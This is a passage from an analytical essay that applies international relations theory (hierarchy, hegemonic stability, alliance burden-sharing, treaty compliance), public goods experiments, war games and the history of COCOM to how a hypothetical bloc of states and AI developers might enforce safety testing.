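| American troops in the country | Troops divided by the host's population | Panama | Share of safety tests that the leader's staff carry out |
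| Alliances with states that are not American allies | 1 if there are none, 1/2 if there is one, 1/5 if there are four; 0 for states not allied with the United States | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe | Other suppliers of capable models |
| Exchange rate | Four steps, from a floating currency to adopting the dollar | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America | Whether the state sets its own test standards or adopts the leader's |
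| Dependence on American trade | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the same figure for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council | Canada | Share of computing power that comes from the leader |

The first two indicators make up an index of security hierarchy and the last two an index of economic hierarchy. On both indexes, a score of 1 is the highest that any country reached in 1995.

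Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, found that states in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence relative to GDP than other states did. *Rules and Enforcement*, an online course text, reanalyses his data with a different statistical model and finds the same pattern. In this model, a rise of one full point in security hierarchy goes with defence spending about 77 per cent lower (coefficient −1.46, standard error 0.50). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 38 to 91 per cent. Few countries score as high as one point, and a rise of 0.1 would go with a reduction of about 14 per cent. Economic hierarchy made no statistically significant difference.

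The course text also reports that the predicted chance of a country starting a militarised dispute in a given year falls from about 8 per cent at the bottom of the security index to under 1 per cent at scores between 2 and 3, which very few countries reached. Economic hierarchy again had no clear effect. In these data, only military protection is associated with military restraint, which is a reason to doubt that a bloc would hold together through chips and market access alone.

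Lake reports three other patterns. Followers are more open to trade, especially with other followers of the same leader. The leader is more likely to come to a follower's aid in a crisis. Followers are more likely to join the leader's wars, though often only in name. Nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars, and many contributed few or no troops.

Hierarchy may not cause all of these effects. When Lake adds variables for each region to his models, the effects of hierarchy usually stop being significant. He attributes this to hierarchies clustering by region, which makes the effects of hierarchy and region hard to separate, but something else that neighbours share could also be responsible. *The Security Benefits of Hegemony*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, found problems in how an early version of the study coded its data, although the post's author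 suspected that the finding was right. Cause may also run in both directions. *Hierarchy and War* (Van Beek, Lopate and colleagues, 2025) models war and hierarchy as parts of one process in which each affects the other.

In *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017) recall their earlier finding that most countries spend less on defence when they host more American troops, but that NATO members spend more. They suggest that a follower's response depends on its neighbours. If the leader protects one state but not those around it, the neighbours may feel threatened, and the protected state still needs forces of its own. If the leader protects the whole neighbourhood, each state can spend less on defence. By analogy, a member of an AI bloc might rely on the leader's safety tests only if the other members do too.

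### When coercion looks like consent

Lake calls a relationship a hierarchy only if the weaker state accepts it. He counts foreign troops as a sign of acceptance where the host builds its own defence plans around them, and a long failure to find other trading partners as tacit acceptance of American influence. But a state might keep foreign troops because it can't get rid of them, and trade with a giant neighbour because nobody else is close by.

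Panama ranked highest on the 1995 security index. Only six years earlier, the United States had launched an operation from its bases in Panama to overthrow and seize the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega. Panama may have accepted American authority afterwards, but a count of troops can't establish whether it did.

Goodhart (2021) objects that scholars often infer legitimacy from support for an order, although legitimacy is only one reason to support it. Better evidence would come from moments when disobedience carries little penalty, as in the case of the sanctions on Cuba. The Organization of American States lifted its mandatory sanctions in 1975, while the United States was relaxing its own trade ban, and did not follow when the United States toughened its sanctions again from 1981. At least some of the earlier support for the sanctions had apparently depended on pressure or circumstance.

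Who consents within a state also matters. Lake's later article *Legitimating Power* (2013) recognises that hierarchy creates winners and losers inside the weaker states, and so affects which coalitions rule them. A government that owes its position to the leading state will accept that state's commands whatever its own citizens think.

*Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* draws on republican political theory and proposes judging hierarchies by domination and coercion instead of by consent. In that theory, one party dominates another if it could interfere at will, even if it never does, while coercion involves an actual threat. A leader that could cut off a member's access to AI models overnight would dominate that member even without threatening it, and a researcher who looked only for threats and quarrels would miss this domination.

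### Whether order needs a leader at all

Charles Kindleberger's *The World in Depression* (1973) blames the length and depth of the 1930s slump partly on the absence of a leader. Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy, and the United States was unwilling to. In his account, a leader would have kept its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, kept lending abroad in bad times and supplied emergency credit during a panic. This idea grew into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and orderly world economy depends on a single dominant power.

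The ten-party example in the formal models shows why a leader might do this. A party that contributed to safety gave up 1, and each party gained 0.4, so no party would contribute on its own. If one party were large enough to gain 1.2 from its own contribution, it would contribute regardless of what the others did, and they would all benefit.

In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), Duncan Snidal argued that a small group can take the place of a declining leader. Suppose a contribution costs 1 and benefits every state, whoever makes it. The leader's return from each contribution falls to 0.6, while a second state's rises to 0.6. Neither would now contribute alone, but if both contribute, each gets back 1.2. Neither gains by withdrawing, because the other would then stop contributing too.

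Snidal also questioned the idea that a leader generously supplies public goods. A state strong enough to provide order alone may also be strong enough to make others pay for it, and if it can exclude them from the benefit, it can charge them for access. Both accounts fit AI safety, given Blomquist and colleagues' distinction between low risk and the tools that produce it. A leader could provide low risk freely while demanding something in return for the tools.

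Robert Keohane responds to the theory in *After Hegemony* (1984) by arguing that institutions can outlast the power that set them up. They give states information about one another's conduct, make new agreements easier to reach and let states build reputations they want to protect. A dominant power helps with the hard work of creating an institution, but maintaining one is easier because members already benefit from it and would have to repeat that work if they let it collapse.

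The history of the monetary system after the Second World War supports him only in part. Lake recounts that the major Western European countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and that by 1975 the United States had ended this arrangement, largely for domestic reasons. The International Monetary Fund survived and took on other functions, so the institution outlasted the leader's commitment, but it couldn't make the leader keep it.

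In *Dominance and subordination in world politics*, Lake (2014) contrasts the order among Western states since 1945 with its absence elsewhere. His earlier comparison of eight regions found that those under stronger American hierarchy were generally more peaceful. He concedes that Southeast Asia does not fit. ASEAN, its regional association, became a security organisation only after the United States withdrew from Vietnam, and largely outside American control. It later stalled amid an economic crisis and disputes between members. States can evidently build some order without a leader, though perhaps not a very robust one.

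### Small allies that let the leader pay

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), explained why large allies tend to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. In an illustration with invented numbers, a unit of shared protection costs 8.5. A large ally values the first unit at 20, the second at 18, the third at 16 and so on. A small ally values each unit half as much, at 10, 9, 8 and so on.

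On its own, the small ally would buy two units of protection. In the alliance it buys none, because the large ally buys six and a seventh would be worth only 4 to the small ally, less than it costs. The alliance also ends up with too little protection, because a seventh and an eighth unit would each be worth more to the two allies together than it costs.

Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that allies share the cost of each additional unit of protection in proportion to how much each benefits from it. If the small ally pays a third of the price of every unit, both allies want eight units. Urging the small ally to be fair would not have this effect, because the amount it pays would still not depend on how much protection the alliance buys.

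American officials worried about this when they founded NATO. According to Lake, they insisted on an article committing members to "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", and members later had to justify any shortfall in an annual review. The Americans also had a stronger threat, which was to rearm West Germany with or without its neighbours' consent.

The low defence spending of America's followers fits Lake's theory and Olson and Zeckhauser's equally well. Lake argues that followers spend less because they have given up some autonomy in exchange for protection, while Olson and Zeckhauser argue that small allies get protection while contributing little. The theories differ on what followers give in return, which spending figures don't measure. In an AI bloc, members that did little testing of their own might be trusting followers or free riders, and the leader would probably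 consider them free riders while they considered the arrangement a fair exchange.

### Fear of being dropped and fear of being dragged in

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that every ally has to balance. Abandonment means that a partner leaves the alliance or fails to help when needed. Entrapment means being pulled into a partner's conflict over interests the ally does not share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. An ally that commits itself more firmly is less likely to lose its partner, but it also encourages the partner to take risks and finds it harder to stay out of any conflict that results.

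The balance between fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment depends largely on how much each ally needs the other. A highly dependent ally fears abandonment more and will follow its partner further than it would like. A leader with many followers has less to fear from losing one of them, but a reckless follower might still entrap it in a war. Lake notes that leaders deliberately leave some doubt about whether they will defend a follower, so that followers don't start quarrels expecting protection. He describes American troops in South Korea as both drawing the United States into any war that the North started and restraining the South from provoking one.

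In an AI bloc, abandonment could mean that a member loses access to the leader's models just after closing its national testing programme to rely on them. Entrapment could mean that a member joins the leader's race against an outsider, and suffers the outsider's retaliation, for the sake of the leader's technical lead. A member with no other source of models would be exposed to both risks, with little influence over how fast the leader raced and no good way to leave.

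### Leaders that bind themselves, and leaders that hold the network

John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that has just won a major war can make its position last longer by limiting its own power. Weaker states risk being abandoned or exploited by such a state, so it gives them a voice in institutions and follows agreed procedures, and they accept its leadership in return. The leader gives up some short-term advantage so that it doesn't have to enforce its position constantly. Ikenberry thinks democracies can do this more credibly because other states can watch their decisions being debated and lobby the people who make them.

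A leader strong enough to need binding may also be strong enough to break free. If the stakes are high enough, no institution can physically prevent it from using its power. Self-binding can still work where breaking free is difficult or slow. A promise to consult members is easy to break, but a leader that had put essential equipment in another country would need time to replace it, and the members could use that time to respond.

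In Stafford and Trager's bargain between an AI leader and a laggard, sharing discoveries binds the leader because it gives away part of the leader's advantage. By inference, this suggests that members of a testing bloc should value joint control of test facilities, or copies of the tools, more than a guarantee of access.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how a leading state can gain power without giving other states anything. Global networks for payments or data tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because new users want to connect where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States obtained data from SWIFT after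 the September 11 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

To gain power over other states from a hub, a state must host it and have laws and agencies that can compel its owner to act. Companies usually own AI models and data centres, so a government that hosts them has this power only to the extent that it can give those companies orders.

Hubs lose some of their value when a leader uses them to coerce other states, because threatened states then look for alternatives. A bank might find another messaging service within months, but a country that wanted to make its own advanced chips would probably need many years. A leader that controls chips can therefore be less restrained than one that controls a messaging service, at least for a while.

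Lake, Ikenberry, and Farrell and Newman would each explain a bloc's obedience to its leader differently. Lake would say that members obey in return for order, Ikenberry that the leader has restrained itself enough to be safe to follow, and Farrell and Newman that the leader controls a chokepoint, so leaving would do members too much harm. If another supplier appeared, members who obeyed only because of the chokepoint should start to leave, while those who valued the leader's order or restraint would have a reason to stay.

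### Whether members comply because they fear punishment

If realists are right that each state looks after itself, treaties should have little effect unless somebody enforces them. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) attributes the neglect of research on compliance after the Second World War to the dominance of realist thinking. Scholars who did study compliance found that states mostly kept their agreements and that enforcement seemed to play little part.

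The best-known explanation of why states break treaties comes from Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argue that violations are seldom deliberate. More often the treaty is unclear, the state lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed in ways it can't control. They think punishing such a state does little good, and instead recommend clearer rules, better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. They also distrust sanctions because only major powers can impose them alone, and mostly on weaker countries.

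Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary, because states avoid treaties they expect to break. They compare this to school orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. A school board member counts about equally few wrong notes at their concerts and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music.

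The depth of a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues use a model of two states, which would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent, to illustrate why deeper treaties need stronger punishments. As a treaty becomes more ambitious, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. To sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, each state must be ready to punish a violation for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only 37.19 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that a benefit one period away is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit now.

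Several real treaties look shallow by this measure. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of launchers but let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol required came before states had ratified it. Later arms treaties made much deeper cuts without strong enforcement, which seems to count against Downs and colleagues. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. The reply is fair, but it also shows how much their argument depends on guesses about what would otherwise have happened.

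Trade provides a better test because its rules became more demanding over time. Under GATT, the World Trade Organization's predecessor, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The WTO had more demanding rules and made retaliation automatic unless all members objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted these rules without the stronger enforcement. Their evidence shows that demands and enforcement increased together, as they would expect, but it does not prove that the rules needed the penalties.

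Some breaches appear deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", but that vagueness hardly explains why a ship's size was misreported. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations and did little about those it suspected. Better monitoring would have helped only if someone had been prepared to act on the findings.

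Both sides are probably right about different breaches. Thurnherr's work on AI safety institutes gives the Chayeses some support, because an institute that doesn't know what information to ask for will perform badly however honest it is, and punishing it would not teach it what to ask for. But clearer guidance and more training would not help if a developer with expert testers hides a bad result.

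Judging the depth of an AI agreement requires knowing how much testing its members did before they joined. If developers already tested each model for four weeks, they would all comply with a four-week rule, but it would add no safety. A twelve-week rule might lead to several breaches and still add far more testing.

### Who can punish the leader of an AI bloc

Suppose one state hosts the developers of the strongest models, controls the supply of advanced chips and runs the only laboratories that can test the models properly. Six other states join its bloc, and all seven agree to hold back any model that fails a safety test. No bloc exists in quite this form, and the numbers that follow are invented.

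A leader can easily enforce commitments against a follower. If a follower releases a model that failed testing, it might gain 5, but the leader can then cut off access worth 2 to it in every later round. When a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 of one now, the follower loses 18, so it should comply. The threat is believable because the leader would lose little by cutting off one small partner. Leaders have carried out threats of this kind, as when the United States suspended its alliance obligations to New Zealand in 1986.

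Now suppose the leader gains 5 by releasing a failed model of its own. Each of the other six members can withdraw something worth 0.1 a round to the leader, such as data, customers or political support. If all six withdraw, the leader loses 5.4, which is just enough to deter it. If one of them stays, the leader loses only 4.5 and comes out ahead by cheating, so it needs to win over only one member. Each member that withdraws gives up access worth 18 to reduce the leader's payoff by 0.9, and would be better off forgiving the leader.

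The leader can also make its breach hard to prove. It runs the laboratories, so it reports the results and can argue about what counts as a failure. If its legal control over data centres lets it see what members are running, it can monitor them while they can't monitor it. The Chayeses' most sympathetic explanation for a breach is that the state was unable to comply, but the leader can't claim it was unable to test, because it owns the test facilities.

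Trade again provides a precedent. The WTO's automatic penalties depended on an appeal body to settle disputed rulings. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few members left to hear cases. A state that loses a dispute can now often avoid penalties by filing an appeal. Automatic enforcement had worked against powerful states, including the United States, but it still needed the cooperation of the most powerful state.

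A member with a chokepoint of its own could change the calculation. The leader would lose 27 if such a member withdrew something worth 3 a round to it. Such members may exist in AI, since making the most advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and factories in Taiwan make many of those chips. But Taiwan may not be free to withhold them, because it depends on American military support, and threatening the leader of an AI bloc could put that support at risk. Snyder's fear of abandonment would then deter Taiwan from using its leverage.

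The leader's own institutions might do more to hold it to its commitments. Its courts could enforce a law that required testing, its legislature could demand the results, and its voters could punish a government that hid them. Other members would have to rely on these institutions without controlling them, and the institutions would protect the leader's citizens first. Ikenberry's argument that democracies make safer leaders applies only as far as the relevant facts are public, and it is doubtful that they would be when safety tests involve military or commercial secrets.

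The remaining check on the leader is the members' ability to leave. Lake counts independent alliances as a sign of autonomy because a state with other allies is harder to command. A member that could buy adequate models or tests from an outsider would give up less by punishing the leader, perhaps 0.5 a round instead of 2, so its threat to punish would be more credible. A closed bloc may forbid such trade, much as Western states jointly restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The ban would help keep dangerous technology away from outsiders, but it would also make members more dependent on a leader they cannot punish.

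## What experiments and war games show about groups in competition

Several of the models above predict that members won't punish a cheat if doing so leaves them worse off, and that cooperation then breaks down. Experiments can test this with real people and money. Most use a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally among the players. Together they earn the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. Contributing can stand in for any burdensome obligation, such as testing a model properly before release.

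### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter recruited 112 students in Zurich to play in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each member, the same return as in the ten-party example. The students played ten rounds in which they saw what each of the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce somebody's earnings, and ten rounds without this option. Taking away 20 per cent of a player's earnings for the round cost 2 tokens.

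If all the players were selfish and knew that the others were too, the option should have made no difference. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so nobody would fear punishment there, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The students behaved very differently:

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment, all rounds | With punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, last round |
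|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Punishers gave up much less than they destroyed. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 it would have earned by contributing. If each of the others then spends 2 tokens on punishing it, it loses 60 per cent of its earnings and is left with 17.6. The punishers together spend 6 tokens to destroy about 26. In the earlier example of an AI bloc, each follower gave up 18 to make the leader lose 0.9. The experiment is therefore good evidence that members will punish an equal or a weaker party, but hardly any evidence that they would punish a leader they depend on.

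In the fixed groups, 89 per cent of the students punished for contributing less than the maximum contributed more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it until the fourth round, but by the last round they earned about 20 per cent more. Groups that changed every round earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. A testing coalition that deals with one or two releases a year, or whose membership keeps changing, could spend years worse off with punishment than without it.

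Some students also punished people who had contributed more than the average. In a questionnaire afterwards, the reasons included wanting to earn more than the others and wanting revenge on people who had probably punished them earlier. Commercial rivals would have a stronger motive than students to punish a blameless member, since they profit from damaging a competitor.

### Voting members out

Expulsion is a more realistic penalty for a club than a fine. *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested it on 128 Brown University students, who played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a round, and each dollar put into a shared pool paid 0.2 dollars to every member. After each round except the last, members saw one another's past contributions and could vote to expel people. If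 at least half voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group, where players received only 5 dollars a round and couldn't expel anyone. Each member who voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar, worth about one American cent.

Without expulsion, players contributed an average of 67 per cent of what they had in the first round, but only 8 per cent in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, average contributions began at 83 per cent and reached about 98 per cent by the twelfth round. They expelled an average of 4.5 people per game. Other students, who played two games with expulsion and none without, expelled an average of 2.25 people in their first game and 1.25 in their second. Everyone expelled had either contributed the least in the group or contributed the second least and been expelled along with the lowest contributor.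 Total earnings were also higher with expulsion, even counting the players who were expelled.

Votes to expel affected contributions mainly by serving as warnings. Students could see how many votes each person had received, and those who received some votes but not enough for expulsion tended to contribute more in the next round. An AI coalition might give a similar warning by telling a member privately that several others consider its testing inadequate. The developer would presumably want to know who had complained, though the students responded to the votes without knowing who had cast them.

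Members feared expulsion because it cost them so much money. In a full group where everyone contributes everything, each member earns 32 dollars a round. A member who contributes nothing earns 40 dollars that round, but after expulsion earns only 5 a round unless others in the second group contribute, and most of them soon stopped. A member who is expelled therefore gains 8 dollars once and loses 27 in every later round. If A and C expelled developer B, B would keep its models, staff, computing power and customers, so the threat would probably be much weaker than in the experiment.

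Expulsion can also lose the remaining members money. The typical expelled player had just put about 6 dollars into the pool and might have kept contributing that much, which would have been worth about 1.20 dollars a round to each remaining member. Unlike an expelled player, an expelled developer could still harm its former partners through accidents.

Contributions dropped sharply in the final round, when no vote would follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues infer that members had contributed mainly out of fear and had not come to trust one another. They point out that cooperation declines much less at the end of similar games where players can talk. But students who saw cooperation collapse at the end of one game went straight back to high contributions when a second game restored the threat of a vote.

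An AI coalition has no announced final round, but a developer that thinks its next model will settle the race is in much the same position as a student in the final round, and the threat of expulsion is unlikely to deter it. Occasional votes may not be enough either. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a follow-up in which members could vote people out only after round 5 of 15. In one version, they also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained, and the threat of punishment raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

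### Rivalry with another group

Neither experiment included a competing group, but *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008) did. In it, 192 Finnish students played in groups of four, and each student had 20 units of money per round. The experimenters doubled whatever the students put into their group's shared pool and divided it equally among the members. In half of the rounds, they paired each group with another and compared earnings. The group that earned more received twice the difference, and the other group lost the same amount.

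Over ten rounds, students earned an average of 333 units with competition and 251 without it. Average earnings could range from 200, if nobody contributed, to 400. These results imply that students contributed an average of about 13 of their 20 units a round with competition and about 5 without. When their group had a rival, students also saw its members more as collaborators and reported more anger at those who contributed less than they did.

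Judging by the game's payoffs, competition from D would probably make A, B and C test less carefully. Without a rival group, a player who puts one unit into the pool gets 0.5 back, a net loss of 0.5. With a rival, the same unit also improves the group's position by enough to bring the player another 0.5, so the player breaks even. Rivalry encouraged contributions in the experiment because they helped the group win, but a safety test that delays a release may help D win. If a contribution in the experiment set the group back by as much as it had helped, the player would lose 1, and rivalry would make people less willing to contribute.

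This fits the earlier argument that competition with D makes membership more valuable but delay more harmful to members. A coalition could look increasingly united while its members became steadily less cautious.

Puurtinen and Mappes warn against concluding that group competition generally makes people better off. Their game made one group's gain equal the other's loss, whereas real conflicts can harm both sides, as an AI race would if it ended in a disaster with a badly tested model.

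The stakes of the rivalry also seem to affect cooperation. Egas, Kats and colleagues argue in *Human cooperation by lethal group competition* that conflict between groups had no lasting effect in earlier experiments because the groups were fighting over luxuries. When they eliminated the weakest groups from the game, cooperation within groups lasted. Developers who believe that only a few companies will survive may therefore be very loyal to their partners, but they would not necessarily use that loyalty to slow down.

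### Whom bystanders protect and punish

*Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes an experiment that the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran in Papua New Guinea with two indigenous groups that were not hostile to each other. Each session had 18 participants, who played in groups of three. A divider received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decided how much to give to a receiver. An observer had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 on punishing the divider. Each kina spent took 3 from the divider. Observers decided in advance how to respond to every possible gift, so the researchers learned how they would have treated stingy dividers even if the actual divider was generous.

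The researchers varied which of the three people belonged to the same group. The last column of the table below gives a possible counterpart in an AI coalition, where the observer is a member deciding whether to act.

| Divider | Receiver | How hard observers punished unfair gifts | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Observer's group | Hardest | D harms a member |
| Observer's group | Observer's group | Hard | One member harms another |
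| Observer's group | Outsider | Much less | A member harms D |
| Outsider | Outsider | Much less | D harms another outsider |

Observers cared most about whether the victim belonged to their own group. They were also more lenient towards a divider from their own group than towards an outsider who had treated a member of their group equally badly. The dividers expected this and were less likely to share equally when the observer came from their own group.

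Fairness towards outsiders also depended more on fear of punishment. Bernhard and colleagues estimated that, without any threat of punishment, people would have given 57 per cent of the average gift when divider and receiver belonged to the same group, but only 20 per cent when they didn't. Outsiders did get something in every version of the game, and observers punished unfairness towards them to some extent, so the norm of sharing extended beyond the group.

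If AI coalitions behave similarly, members will react strongly when an outsider releases a dangerous model that harms a member's customers, but mildly when one of their own releases a model that harms an outsider's customers. The members could then follow their own rules fairly well while outsiders bore the risks. A regulator or testing body that belonged to neither side could better protect outsiders, as long as it didn't come to see the members as its own group.

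Clans are very different from companies. The groups in Papua New Guinea had a shared history and identity, while employees move between AI developers and may feel more loyalty to their profession than to a coalition. Bernhard's observers also weren't competing with the dividers, whereas a developer seeking market share might punish a fellow member more harshly than those observers did.

### A catastrophe with an unknown threshold

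Players in all these games know what a contribution is worth, but AI developers don't know how much testing is enough to prevent a disaster, or how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous. Barrett, whose model of self-enforcing agreements appeared above, has studied a similar problem with Astrid Dannenberg in climate policy, where emissions may be fairly harmless up to some threshold and catastrophic beyond it.

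A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether countries know where the threshold is. Ten countries each lose 20 if they fail to prevent a catastrophe, and each unit of prevention costs the country that supplies it 1. If everyone knows that 100 units are enough, each country can supply 10. A country that supplies less saves at most 10 and loses 20, so it has no reason to cheat if it expects the others to supply their 10. The countries have to coordinate, but they don't need threats to keep each other from cheating.

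Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150 units, with equal probability. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to the country that supplies it and 2 to all ten together. Each country therefore prefers to leave the extra unit to the others, so nobody supplies anything and the catastrophe happens. If each had supplied 15 units, they would certainly have prevented it and all would have been better off.

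In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found the same contrast in the laboratory. A known threshold made successful collective action virtually assured, while uncertainty about its location turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect. Players' proposals, pledges and contributions were closely related when they knew the threshold, but when they didn't, they pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

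Partial knowledge of the threshold can be enough to sustain cooperation. In the example above, if the amount needed lies within a range of less than 20 units, each unit in that range is worth more than 1 to the country supplying it, so no country gains by cheating. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that cooperation switches on and off around a dividing line of this kind, and their results strongly supported it. This is somewhat more hopeful than Barrett's comments to Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall nearly to zero, and that it never will.

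For AI, the finding suggests that developers who disagree about how bad a disaster would be may still cooperate if they roughly agree about what would cause it. Research that located the danger more precisely might therefore improve compliance more than vivid warnings or bigger fines. A coalition could also write an exact threshold into its rules, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge. That would make breaches easier to see, but it wouldn't tell members where disaster begins, as the known threshold in the experiment did. A member that went slightly over the limit would know that it had broken the rule but could still believe, perhaps correctly, that nothing terrible would follow.

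### War games about an AI race

War games include details that experiments leave out. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies, and facilitators decide what follows from their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

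Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and players repeatedly turned to international agreements as a solution. Maintaining those agreements was harder than reaching them. Companies' interests did not always match those of their governments, weak cybersecurity could change the course of the race, and unexpected crises sometimes overturned the players' arrangements. The laboratory games leave out all of these complications. In a public goods game, for example, nobody can steal the pool, and players do not need their government's permission to contribute.

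The games are more useful for finding ways a coalition might break down than for estimating how often it would. Facilitators decide how fast the technology advances and whether a secret project is discovered, so their own assumptions help determine whether cheating benefits the cheater. No comparison group plays the same game without the possibility of an agreement. Players who have come to learn about the risks of AI may also be more willing to compromise than a real negotiator, and they lose nothing by giving up an imaginary lead. Running forty-three games doesn't remove these problems, because the same design and kind of facilitator can bias every game in the same way. The games also predate the AI systems and agreements of 2025 and 2026, so they are best read as a record of how people thought a race might go.

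### From students to companies

The experiments allow clean comparisons, but most of the players were students with little at stake. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $32 each in two hours, including a fee for turning up, and those at Brown earned about $25. People in Papua New Guinea still paid to punish when a day's wages were at stake, so the behaviour isn't limited to small sums. But a decisive lead in AI would be worth far more, and these results don't show whether people's willingness to punish would grow as much as the temptation to cheat.

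How accurately members can see each other's contributions may matter even more than the stakes. The students in the punishment and expulsion games saw everyone's contributions exactly, and they still sometimes punished the wrong people. A testing coalition would have much noisier evidence, which in the earlier calculation could make punishment fail altogether.

Companies also make decisions differently. Fehr and Gächter attribute much of the punishment to a dislike of being the "sucker" who contributes while others free ride. An engineer at A who discovers that B skipped its tests may well be furious. But A's lawyers might worry about a lawsuit, its sales staff might prefer to keep quiet about a problem that all developers share, and its directors might want B's help next month. The engineer's anger may therefore have little effect on what the company decides. On the other hand, a company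 might be more consistent than a student, because it can write a penalty into a contract and make someone responsible for applying it.

These differences matter less for obligations that are easy to check, come up repeatedly and rarely decide who wins the race, such as B's duty to send its model for testing by an agreed date or to pass on a security warning within a week. For these, the experiments give fairly good grounds for expecting quick, easily imposed penalties to work among members of similar strength. But a coalition would be going well beyond anything observed in a laboratory if it relied on its members' indignation to settle whether B had searched hard enough for a dangerous ability before a release worth billions.

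## What earlier state clubs did to members and outsiders

Governments have run closed clubs for decades with much more at stake than the students in the experiments had, but nobody can rerun that history with one rule changed. Three examples, some of which AI coalition proposals cite as precedents, are a committee that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc, an alliance that cut off New Zealand, and a group of nuclear exporters that made an exception for India. The United States was the strongest member of all three.

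### How COCOM worked

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in January 1950 and disbanded in March 1994. It eventually had 17 members, which were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia, which joined late. They drew up lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without the others' consent. Members argued little about weapons and nuclear materials. Most disputes were about dual-use goods, such as computers and jet engines, which have both civilian and military uses.

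*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, doubts that COCOM's founders ever wrote their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to obey a decision, so every decision had to be unanimous. This informality may have kept the group together. West German officials told the researchers that COCOM would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly.

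American aid held COCOM together at first. In 1949, the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold forbidden goods to the communist bloc, but it never did. When an ally wanted to make such a sale, COCOM could grant an exception, which gave the president grounds to let the aid continue. By 1955, aid had fallen to about $2 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion, so the threat was losing its force.

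Control over American technology lasted longer. Under American law, a French company that had bought a licensed American product needed the US government's permission to resell it, much as an American company did.

COCOM's lists grew and shrank with the fear of war, from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then down to 118 by July 1958. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment*, the best-known history of COCOM, examines how members came to cooperate effectively. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge that the committee worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had agreed on a narrow list of militarily important goods. Discipline weakened in the 1970s, as relations with the Soviet Union improved and members asked for more exceptions.

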